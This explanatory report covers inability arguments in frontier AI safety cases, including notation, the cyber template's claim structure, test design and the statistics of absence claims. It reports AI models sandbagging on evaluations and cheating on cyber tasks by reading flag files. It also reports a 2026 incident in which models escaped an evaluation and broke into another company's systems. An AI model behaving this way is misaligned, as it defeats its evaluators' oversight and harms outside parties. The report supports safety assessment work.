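# Inability Arguments in Safety Cases for Frontier AI

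## What an inability argument claims and how it is written down

In an inability argument, a developer argues that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can be released because it cannot cause a particular harm, even without safeguards. The argument is part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power. The UK first formally introduced them for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

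Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, dates mostly from 2024. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), published that November, gives the fullest template so far for an inability argument. It concerns cyberattacks and came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

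A safety case must explain why a system is safe, which a developer can fail to do even after following every item on a list of good practices. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe, and the developer must convince them otherwise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In the paper's sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The scope covers a model open to anyone with a free account, and it allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software. If the model improves by more than that, the developer must write a new case.

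### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four families. A developer making an inability argument might write: "Even on an unmonitored server with ample computing power, this model could not carry out a catastrophic cyberattack." In a control argument, the developer concedes that the model is capable of harm but claims that safeguards prevent it: "With free access to the internet the model could develop a weapon of mass destruction, but our monitoring prevents it." In a trustworthiness argument, the developer relies on how the model behaves: "The model could do great damage, but it follows our rules wherever we can test it reliably." In a deference argument, people accept the judgment of other AI systems: "AI advisers at least as reliable as human experts have judged this model safe."

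Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these families in roughly that order as systems grow more capable. Inability still matters in the later arguments, because a control argument must show that neither the users nor the system is able to get around the controls.

The inability claim itself is a strong one, because it covers every realistic setting. Clymer and colleagues break it into six parts:

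- A red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, has identified ways to cause the harm with an unrestricted system.
- The team has designed proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans.
- The system fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning (further training on examples of success).
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
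- The system will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, whatever it learns and however people modify it.
- The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the people who will use the system.

Only the third item is a test result. The others are reasons to think the result is meaningful, and Clymer and colleagues single out the last as potentially difficult to justify. Users will build software around a model to extend what it can do, and a red team is unlikely to find the best version of that software before they do.

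### Why inability came first

Goemans and colleagues consider inability the simplest and best understood reason to expect that a system will not do something. A developer who argues from inability does not have to show that a safeguard will hold against a determined attacker, or that a model will behave as well in public as it did in testing.

Developers were already making inability arguments without writing them down. The AI Security Institute's announcement of its *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* describes inability as the implicit argument behind any use of capability tests to show that a system is safe. Company safety frameworks followed the same pattern, setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and treating a system below them as needing no extra protection. Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case would also have to justify the thresholds themselves and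 the belief that a system below them is safe enough to release.

Writing the argument out lets critics dispute a particular step instead of the whole conclusion. The AI Security Institute reports that feedback on the template revealed many such disagreements. The institute also says that confidence in the conclusion should fall as a system's scores approach the danger thresholds, because doubts about the tests and the thresholds then matter more.

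### Claims, Arguments, Evidence

Safety engineers draw arguments as diagrams, usually in one of two notations, so that reviewers don't have to work out the structure from prose.

In Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a claim is a statement about the world that is either true or false, such as "the system cannot help a novice break into a power station". Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results, expert opinion or an independent review. CAE uses "argument" narrowly, to mean the rule that links evidence to a claim, or smaller claims to a larger one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) lists five standard kinds of argument, of which an inability case mainly needs three.

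Decomposition splits a claim into parts. A developer might show that a system poses no cyber risk by listing the important ways it could assist an attack and addressing each. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing that is easier to check. Evidence incorporation attaches evidence directly to a claim once the claim is specific enough for a document or measurement to support it.

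Each of these steps holds only under some condition, and in CAE the author writes that condition down as a side-claim. For the decomposition above, the side-claim is that the list of attacks is complete. (Goemans and colleagues add in a footnote that they also presume many acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.)

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of an argument that needs a side-claim. A developer claims that it can detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. It supports this with three sub-claims, about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and running an emergency protocol. All three could be true and the developer could still miss the deadline if staff delayed between activities. The conclusion follows only with the side-claim that the activities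 run in sequence and without delay. The developer joins the three sub-claims with "and", and the side-claim justifies drawing the conclusion from them.

The same example contains a questionable substitution. The developer claims that no novel attack in the past caused more than $1 billion of damage in the week after its detection, and infers that no AI-enabled attack will do so either. This inference depends on the side-claim that the past is a fair guide to attacks of a new kind.

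A defeater is a stated reason why some part of the case might fail. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types. Suppose a developer claims that its system is poor at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers exploit, and cites a low test score. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a report that the system has found serious flaws in a widely used program. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a broken tool that spoiled half the test runs. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the score, though accurate, does not support the claim. For example, the test problems might look nothing like real software.

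### Goal Structuring Notation

The alternative is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) currently defines it. GSN has six core elements.

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, written as a full sentence |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A short description of the reasoning that links a goal to its sub-goals |
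| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | A definition, or a pointer to background information |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The author's reason for a goal's inclusion or wording, or for a choice of strategy |

Two kinds of arrow connect these elements. A SupportedBy arrow has a solid head and runs from a goal to the sub-goals, strategies or solutions that support it, or from a strategy to its sub-goals. An InContextOf arrow has a hollow head and links a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. The arrows cannot form loops, so no goal can support itself.

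The two notations overlap a good deal. Claims in one correspond to goals in the other, arguments to strategies, and evidence to solutions (*Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, 2024). They differ mainly in how an author records the conditions around a claim.

### One fragment in both notations

Goemans and colleagues illustrate substitution with an argument that a system is poor at finding vulnerabilities because it failed a vulnerability-discovery test suite, given that the suite and the test conditions are representative of the real world. The table shows this argument in CAE, with a line of evidence added at the bottom. The GSN version beside it was written for this report.

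| Content | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system is poor at finding vulnerabilities. | Claim | Goal G1 |
| A vulnerability is a flaw that allows unauthorised access or disruption. | Accompanying text | Context C1, attached to G1 |
| Performance on the test suite stands in for performance in the real world. | Argument (substitution) | Strategy S1, below G1 |
| The suite and the test conditions are representative of the real world. | Side-claim, attached to the argument | Assumption A1, attached to S1 |
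| Test suites of this kind are common practice in cybersecurity. | Accompanying text | Justification J1, attached to S1 |
| The AI system failed the test suite. | Sub-claim | Goal G2, below S1 |
| Report of the test results | Evidence | Solution Sn1, below G2 |

The row on representativeness matters most, and its translation is not exact. A developer can support a side-claim with experiments or expert opinion, like any other claim, but a GSN assumption is by definition a statement without support. A developer who has evidence that the suite is representative should therefore redraw A1 as a further goal, G3, below the strategy and next to G2. Leaving A1 as an assumption implies to reviewers, even if unintentionally, that the developer offers no evidence for it.

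Goemans and colleagues wrote their template in Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation. They chose it over Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which they described as the other common notation, because CAE diagrams are less complicated and so easier for readers new to both. They did not argue that CAE gives a sounder case. A few months earlier, Clymer and colleagues had summarised their example cases in GSN, in line with UK practice.

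### What readers see and miss in each notation

CAE shows the type of each step and the condition, or side-claim, on which it depends. A reviewer of an inability case can then check the support for each side-claim in turn, but only if the author has included them. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that they often leave side-claims out when outlining a case, for conciseness, although a real application would need them in full. For unfinished steps, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) suggest in *Assurance 2.0* adding a dummy side-claim that something is missing and leaving it without evidence as a constant reminder.

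The published template has a gap of this kind. Feakins and colleagues object that one of its claims, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, rests directly on evidence with no argument in between. The criticism is fair, because plans for monitoring and emergency shutdown do not by themselves show that there is no risk, and the diagram does not explain how they support the claim. Barrett and colleagues' seven-day example is an attempt to fill in this part of the template, and it required several new claims and side-claims. GSN would not have prevented the omission, since its rules let an author connect a goal directly to a solution and leave out the strategy between a goal and its sub-goals.

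GSN shows the context of an argument better than CAE does. Definitions and assumptions have their own shapes and apply to everything below the point where the author attaches them. A hollow diamond marks any goal not yet developed. GSN also lets authors divide a large case into modules, which CAE does not support, according to *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019). Modules would help a developer whose full safety case has separate teams working on cyber, biological and other risks. The 2021 version of the standard, from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, made doubts easier to draw by adding a dashed "Challenges" arrow for objections and a cross for any element an objection has defeated.

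The context element is GSN's weak spot because readers can interpret it in different ways. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, took a standard example in which a context box reads "Control System Definition" and found three plausible readings. The box could mean that the system in operation matches the definition, it could only identify which system the argument is about, or it could point to a document for further details. The first reading makes the box a premise, so the conclusion loses its support if that premise is false. In an inability case, a context box that reads "Model version 3, as tested" is similarly ambiguous. Some readers may take it as a label, while others take it as an assurance that the developer will release exactly the model it tested, which someone should check.

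Neither kind of diagram makes an argument true, as the working group says of GSN. Barrett and colleagues warn that a carefully drawn case can still contain circular reasoning and shifts of meaning. In the fragment above, "finding vulnerabilities" could mean spotting known flaws in short practice programs in the test report, but finding unknown flaws in power grid software in the top claim. The conclusion would then not follow, even if the diagram were correctly drawn in either notation.

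## Building the cyber template from the top claim to the test score

Goemans and colleagues arrange their template in levels, and a builder works down from the top claim until every branch ends in a document or a measurement. In the labels, C marks a claim, E marks evidence and D marks a defeater, and the first number gives the level. A label ending in x, such as C3.x, marks a side-claim, which is usually that the builder has left out nothing important.

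### The top claim

The top claim, C1.1, is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. A complete safety case would also include similar claims about other dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control, which the paper mentions but does not develop. Whoever builds the safety case must first specify how the system will be released. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers but cannot recall one that the public can download, so a case for open release requires more foresight about future attacks.

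Goemans and colleagues define "unacceptable" in words rather than with a number because, they argue, nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI, and tying test scores to one would suggest rigour that does not exist. They concede that a threshold in words leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Barrett and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a developer can either claim outright that a system is safe or make a weaker claim, such as a cap on the probability of losses above some amount, with more confidence.

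This wording leaves the hardest judgement, how much risk is acceptable, outside the safety case. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says that the template does not address where thresholds should lie, which governments agreed to work on together at the 2024 Seoul summit. Goemans and colleagues also leave out the system's benefits, because they presume that whoever sets the acceptable level of risk has already counted them. In contrast, industry guidance in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that firms must also weigh how their models help defenders, since many cyber skills are useful for both attack and defence.

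### Conventional and novel attacks

The builder next divides cyber risk into two claims. C2.1 covers conventional attacks, which rely on well-understood techniques already in use. The claim is that the system would not uplift threat actors in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. C2.2 is that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, which use methods that nobody yet knows.

A developer can test only for known attacks, so the evidence for C2.2 concerns what the developer will do after release. Goemans and colleagues ask for monitoring of the system, its use and the wider threat landscape (E2.1), a protocol for revising the safety case when something new turns up (E2.2), and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline (E2.3). This branch of the inability argument therefore rests on the developer's readiness to react rather than on inability.

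The first defeater is that harm from a novel attack could spread faster than the developer can notice and respond, especially when people run an open model where the developer can't monitor it (D2.1). The second is that developers have strong commercial reasons not to shut a product down (D2.2). Even a prompt shutdown may not help for long, because open models may soon match the model that was shut down. AISI found that two open models performed about as well on its cyber tasks as the best closed models released four or five months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

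Anthropic's published monitoring gives an idea of what E2.1 might contain. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts linked to misuse and matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a database of the tactics and techniques that attackers use. This is useful evidence about conventional attacks, but the database doesn't cover unknown techniques. Barrett and colleagues point out that if some doubt about the monitoring remains, the developer has to assess the remaining risk, which is difficult because it comes from attacks that nobody can describe in advance. They suggest putting more weight on resilience.

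Side-claim C2.x is that conventional and novel attacks together cover every possibility. The template assumes this without evidence, on the grounds that the two categories are opposites. Its definitions don't quite support this. A technique that researchers have published but no attacker has used is not conventional, because it is not "currently observed", and not novel, because it is not unknown. Defining a novel attack as any attack that is not conventional would close the gap.

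### Threat actors and the easiest risk models

Under C2.1 the builder lists risk models, each combining a threat actor, a way of causing harm and a target. The template develops one of them in C3.1, the claim that the system cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. "Uplift" here means only help that lets a threat actor operate at a higher level on a seven-tier scale.

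| Tier | Who belongs to it | Resources for an operation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | Someone with no technical, coding or security expertise, such as a disgruntled worker | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Technical non-expert | Someone with technical skills but little or no security knowledge, such as a data analyst | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Cybersecurity apprentice | Someone with 1–3 years of professional experience, or an opportunistic criminal | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
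| Cybersecurity practitioner | A specialist with 3–10 years of professional experience | Up to $1,000 |
| Cybersecurity expert | No definition given | No definition given |
| Moderately resourced nation state | A state or commercial intrusion company with many kinds of expert | $1–10 million and several months |
| Well-resourced nation state | A state that develops its own advanced systems | $10 million to $1 billion, and years |

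The four lowest tiers have the same budget, so they differ mainly in skill. A single ranking is convenient but leaves out other differences between attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats the time an actor spends on an attack as a separate dimension. It includes tiers for less than a day and for one to seven days, because AI tools may greatly shorten attacks. Guru and colleagues question whether an actor's technical sophistication is a good guide to the risk they pose.

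Developers cannot test every combination of actor, harm and target because there are too many, so Goemans and colleagues tell them to test at least the "easiest" risk models, the ones that require the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a system without even those capabilities is unlikely to be dangerous under other risk models.

This shortcut relies on the doubtful assumption that tasks which are harder for people are also harder for AI. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily completes others that people find hard. Beginners may also not be the easiest people to help. An expert can recognise and discard a bad suggestion, so a system that only confuses a novice might still save an expert weeks of work. A builder who uses the shortcut should check it by testing a few harder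 risk models.

The defence of the selection belongs under C3.x, where the evidence is risk modelling by authoritative third parties or outside validation of the developer's own modelling (E3.1). The defeater is that governments may keep some methods of attack secret (D3.1), which a developer can partly address by working with national cybersecurity authorities. More detailed risk models would make omissions easier to spot. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to specify the vulnerabilities, techniques and stages of an attack as well as its estimated impact. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues for doing risk modelling separately and then using the results in the safety case, because an argument that looks complete can hide some of the risks.

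### Proxy tasks and human baselines

C3.1 is still too broad to test directly, so the builder substitutes proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of text (the flag) hidden in a target system. Scoring is easy to automate because the solver either finds the flag or does not. C4.1 covers a suite of tasks on discovering vulnerabilities, and C4.2 covers a suite on exploiting them. The discovery tasks range from locating a known flaw using a short description to finding complex new flaws that existing tools miss.

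The builder then has to show that the tasks are good proxies (C5.1) and that the pass mark is set correctly (C5.2). To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how people in different tiers would perform with only an internet search to help them. Goemans and colleagues prefer to measure this by experiment but also accept expert estimates (E5.1 and E5.2).

In practice, many of the human completion times are likely to be estimates. AISI timed people on just over a third of its own cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates of how long the rest would take a human expert. A builder who uses someone else's baselines also needs to check how the tiers are defined, because a different definition could change the pass mark considerably. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, equates apprentice level with less than a year of experience, while an apprentice in the template has one to three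 years.

Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the system does badly (D5.1). It would help to have outsiders validate the tasks or to follow a common standard for them. The other defeater at this level is that combined scores may miss what a system can do when its skills interact (D5.2). For example, a system with middling scores on both suites might do better on a real target, where it can use each discovery to decide what to try next.

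C5.x, the second bare assumption in the template, is that the tasks and the thresholds are the only aspects of the proxy that matter. It is weaker than C2.x because no change of definition would make it true.

### Who or what takes the test

The same tasks can give very different results depending on who attempts them. In a fully automated test, an AI agent works alone. In an automated test with human oversight, a person can add prompts, give hints or adjust the agent's software, which shows how much help the system needs to succeed. In a human uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI system and compare the results.

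The builder writes one claim for each set-up (C6.1 to C6.n) and supports the selection (C6.x) with expert input (E6.1). Uplift studies are expensive and hard to run well. Goemans and colleagues recommend looking beyond them because an attacker might build an agent that is more capable than the attacker and a chatbot working together. They name no defeater for this step.

Two studies from the research organisation RAND show why one is needed. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people a set of cyber challenges and let half of them use AI. AI's effect on completing a whole attack was mostly too small to be statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026)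 then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge.

A developer with only the human study might have concluded that novices could not carry out these attacks. The agent ran on newer models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the set-up, but it does show how quickly a reassuring uplift study can go out of date. In the human study, half of the participants with AI access had requests refused, which means the researchers tested the models with safeguards on. This also limits the study as evidence for C2.1, which is about a system without safeguards.

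A fairer comparison would use the same challenges at the same time. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports one such comparison, a 24-hour contest in which people with AI assistance and autonomous agents attempted the same new challenges. Participants received only $10 for completing the study, which illustrates Goemans and colleagues' concern that volunteers in human studies may be less determined than real attackers.

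### The score and the effort behind it

The lowest claim in the template, C7.1, is that the system did not score higher than the cybersecurity apprentice baseline on the suite, in an automated test with human oversight. The evidence (E7.1) is the test result, with an independent review or second analysis to catch mistakes.

A low score means little if the evaluators failed to bring out the system's full ability. The builder therefore adds C7.x, which rules out under-elicitation, and supports it with two further claims.

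C8.1 (misprinted once in the paper's text as C7.1) rules out ordinary under-elicitation, in which evaluators do not try hard enough. The effort required depends on the threat actor. Modest effort may be enough when the attacker is low-skilled, while the most demanding standard involves better prompts, tools, fine-tuning and scaffolding (the software that turns a model into an agent). Evaluators should keep going until further work brings little improvement.

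The evidence includes a reviewed record of the work, adherence to outside guidelines and audits of the developer (E8.1). Evaluators should also watch public leaderboards for new techniques (E8.2) and document their fine-tuning (E8.3). But people who find improvements may keep them secret (D8.1), and a nation state may have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private collection of vulnerabilities (D8.2). The template's remedy for both is a cautious pass mark that leaves room for improvement after release.

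C8.2 is the claim that the system is not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Goemans and colleagues thought sandbagging very unlikely in the models of 2024 and less relevant to misuse than to other risks. Their main evidence is again fine-tuning, because training a model on successful solutions should bring out ability that it has been hiding. They note that this could fail if the solutions don't suit the model or if the training doesn't carry over to new tasks, and they confusingly file both problems under D8.2 as well. A scheming model might also resist the training after a sudden jump in capability (D8.3). Tracking how performance grows across a family of models offers some evidence against such jumps.

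The third bare assumption, C8.x, is that under-elicitation has no other important source. The definitions leave a gap here too, because the template defines ordinary under-elicitation as falling short of what a threat actor could "reasonably" be expected to achieve. If someone discovers an unforeseeable technique a month after release, the original test will have understated the system's ability even though the testers made a reasonable effort and the system did not sandbag.

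### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A developer builds a suite of 40 discovery tasks. A technical non-expert solves 6 of them and a cybersecurity apprentice solves 16. The AI system solves 9 in an automated test with human oversight. The table follows this result up to C3.1.

| Node | What the developer wants to claim | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| C7.1 | The system's 9 is no higher than the apprentice's 16. | A reviewer confirms the result (E7.1). |
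| C7.x | The 9 reflects the system's full ability. | The evaluators tried hard enough (C8.1), the system did not sandbag (C8.2), and there is no other source of under-elicitation (C8.x, assumed). |
| C6.1 | The system is below apprentice level in this set-up. | C7.1 and C7.x both hold. |
| C4.1 | The system is below apprentice level at discovery. | It also falls short in any other set-up that the developer selected, and the selection is adequate (C6.x). |
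| C4.2 | The system is below apprentice level at exploitation. | It needs a separate suite and score. |
| C3.1 | The system cannot uplift a technical non-expert against critical infrastructure. | C4.1 and C4.2 hold, and the suites are adequate (C4.x, which relies on C5.1, C5.2 and the assumed C5.x). |

The test supports only the first row directly. Even if every other row holds, C3.1 is a more limited claim than it sounds. A non-expert who handed the work to the system would solve 9 tasks instead of 6, but this 50% improvement would not count as uplift because 9 is still below 16. Barrett and colleagues advise checking that "uplift" means the same thing throughout a case, and readers of C2.1 may well take it to mean any significant help.

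C3.1 is also about a person using the system, while the score of 9 comes mostly from the system's own work. If the non-expert and the system solved entirely different tasks, they would have 15 between them, one short of the apprentice. Solving just one more task together that neither could solve alone would then match the apprentice and make C3.1 false. Settling whether this would happen requires an uplift study.

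The wording of C7.1 creates a smaller problem. A system that solved exactly 16 tasks would pass because it did not score higher than the apprentice, even though it could raise a non-expert to apprentice level. A builder should require a score below the apprentice's, preferably well below it.

### Gaps the authors admit

Goemans and colleagues list several gaps in their template. Its claims are binary, so C7.1 is true whether the system solves 9 tasks or 15, although 15 should worry a reviewer much more. They suggest attaching probabilities to the claims. They also say that the lack of reliable data on human uplift makes an inability case less credible. The RAND trial, with its mostly insignificant results, only begins to provide that data. Finally, they have no way of knowing when a list of risk models or test set-ups is complete, which they call perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI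 safety cases.

The template also ignores the scale of attacks, because it counts only increases in skill. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. A skilled criminal who did the same might not move up a tier, and the template would then count no uplift.

The template covers AI systems that help human attackers but not systems that act on their own, which its authors considered speculative in 2024. AISI has since reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on an undefended corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. The evaluators set the goal and gave the model its initial access, so it did not decide to attack anyone. But it carried out the attack without a skilled human operator, and anyone building a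 safety case today would need a risk model for attacks carried out this way.

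## Deciding what a poor test score proves

In the worked example, the AI system solved 9 of 40 tasks and the cybersecurity apprentice solved 16. To conclude that the system cannot do an apprentice's work, a developer needs separate evidence that it would do about as badly on other tasks of the same sort, that real attacks would be no easier for it than the tests, and that nobody else could get it to perform much better.

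### Sampling

If the 40 tasks are a random sample from a large pool, and the results are independent of each other, 9 successes imply with 95% confidence that the system would solve no more than about 36% of the pool, just below the apprentice's 40%. With 11 successes, the upper limit would have been above 40%. Even with no successes, it would have been about 7%.

The pass mark is uncertain too. If the score of 16 came from a single apprentice, the true rate could be as low as 27% by the same method, so the two ranges overlap. Testing more apprentices on more tasks would narrow both ranges.

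Similar tasks also provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a standard correction, dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of tasks in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With a correlation of 0.1, forty tasks in four families of ten provide about as much information as 21 independent tasks.

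Kaur's main subject is the clean result, in which testers try n prompts and get no harmful output. Suppose the model's harm rate is either p₁, which is too high, or p₀, which is acceptable. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it strongly favours the acceptable rate. With 520 clean prompts, a p₁ of 0.1% and a p₀ of half that, the ratio is 0.77. If the two rates seemed equally likely before the test, the higher one still has a 44% chance of being correct afterwards. If both rates are ten times as high, that chance falls to about 7%. Kaur also calculates that a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a harmful response. For a harm rate of 0.1%, the same standard requires about 3,000 prompts.

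These figures measure how often a model produces harmful output, not its capability. A model that refuses every request has a harm rate of zero but may still be able to write an exploit. Capability tests also compare much higher rates. In the worked example, if the system's true rate could only be the apprentice's 40% or the non-expert's 15%, its 9 successes would be about seven times as likely at 15% as at 40%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.14 for the higher rate against the lower. That is fairly strong evidence from only 40 tasks.

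A more general version of Kaur's formula, useful for inability arguments, compares how likely a testing procedure is to succeed against a dangerous model and against an acceptable one. If the chances are 90% and 10%, a single failed attempt shifts the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of nine. If both chances are 90%, the failure is not evidence either way. To estimate the chance of success against a dangerous model, evaluators need a positive control, a model that definitely has the capability. If they cannot get apprentice-level work out of that model, they learn little when a new model fails. Kaur finds that laboratories often build reference models of this kind but almost never report how well their procedures work on them.

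Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat absence as something the developer must prove, by naming a success rate that would be dangerous and showing that the model's true rate is below it. They also propose testing in stages, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. They applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

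### Proxies and pass marks

A larger test suite reduces sampling error but does not make the tasks more like real attacks. Kaur points out that a clean result gives no upper bound on harm in deployment unless something links the test to deployment, because dangerous cases could be rare in the test but common in actual use.

A test that is easier than reality does little to weaken an inability argument. AISI acknowledged in 2026 that its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. Success on such a range may therefore overstate what a model could do to a well-defended company, but a model that fails there would probably fail against the company too. Tests weaken the argument more when they are harder than reality in some respect, for instance because the simulated company has no staff whom an attacker could trick. A developer defending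 C5.1, the claim that the tasks are good proxies, should look for ways in which the tasks are harder than real attacks.

Cheating makes test scores harder to interpret. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at a set of cyber tasks. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching for published solutions or reading the flag from the evaluation's own files. Excluding those passes cut the average score from 41.5% to 26.1%. A developer who makes the same correction gets a more reassuring score, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task without it. Blocking the shortcut and running the task again would be safer.

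A model that cheats on a test can also demonstrate capabilities that its score doesn't reflect. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation through a previously unknown vulnerability. They then broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. This showed that they could carry out a real attack, whatever their scores on the evaluation.

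Even a good set of tasks needs a defensible pass mark. *GPT-6 Astra*, an online commentary by noze, reports that OpenAI's model of that name scored 100% on a public test called ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. We can't tell whether 39.0% is a moderate score without knowing how people of different skill levels do on the same version.

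Developers have often left this step out. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) found that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rarely explained why the results indicated safety. OpenAI ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities partly because its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. But its Deep Research system scored 70% on them, and OpenAI did not say what score would be dangerous. Google DeepMind gave no threshold either, though its cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety. On biology, OpenAI placed o3 below its threshold for high risk even though the model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four tests.

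In the template's terms, these reports lacked C5.2, the claim that the pass mark is right. Stein-Perlman could judge only what the companies published. The companies may have had better reasons in private, but a reviewer cannot give them credit for reasons they do not write down.

### Elicitation

Several evaluators have got much higher scores from a model than earlier evaluators did. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case involving buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. Stein-Perlman adds two cases from tests of AI research ability, one of which compares Anthropic's result with that of METR, an independent evaluator.

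| Test | Lower score | Higher score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting buffer overflows (GPT-4 Turbo) | 5% | 71% with one attempt, 100% with several | New scaffolding |
| Part of RE-Bench (Claude Sonnet 3.6) | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR ran the test instead of Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's AI research test | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | Several attempts counted instead of one |

Stein-Perlman says the post's examples are cherry-picked, so they show how large the gap can be rather than how large it usually is. Anthropic also cautioned that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Still, the system in the worked example would match the apprentice at only 1.8 times its current score, and the smallest increase in the table is about 2.4 times. If a similar increase were possible here, the system's measured score would have to be 6 or less for it to stay below the apprentice,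 which is no better than the non-expert does alone.

Repeated attempts could close the gap without any new technique. Suppose the system has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of the 31 tasks it failed. With ten independent attempts at each, it would solve about 12 of them and finish with about 21, well above the apprentice's 16. An attacker can often rerun an agent cheaply, and a working exploit is easy to recognise. Anthropic at one time planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve a 10% success rate considerably.

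Barnett and Thiergart suggest that later models may depend less on scaffolding because developers train them to work as agents, but they call this very uncertain. A model that recognises a test might also sandbag, and fine-tuning corrects for this least well when evaluators have no successful examples to train the model on.

### Whether tests can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that evaluations can set a lower limit on a system's capabilities but not an upper one. A success proves that the system can do a task, but a failure might mean only that the evaluators used the wrong method, and they have no principled way to tell whether they used the best one. A system that narrowly fails every part of a task might also learn what it lacks from examples in its prompt.

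Kaur's analysis supports them on the broadest version of the question, which is whether a model could produce a rare harmful output under any method at all. A clean result barely changes the odds of that, however many prompts the testers use, while one reproducible success changes them a great deal. In a related mathematical result, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) show in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that a finite test can establish a model's average performance on a known mix of tasks but cannot, in general, establish that it behaves a certain way on every task, because the exceptions may all be among the untested ones. An inability claim covers every realistic setting, so it is closer to a claim about every task than to one about average performance.

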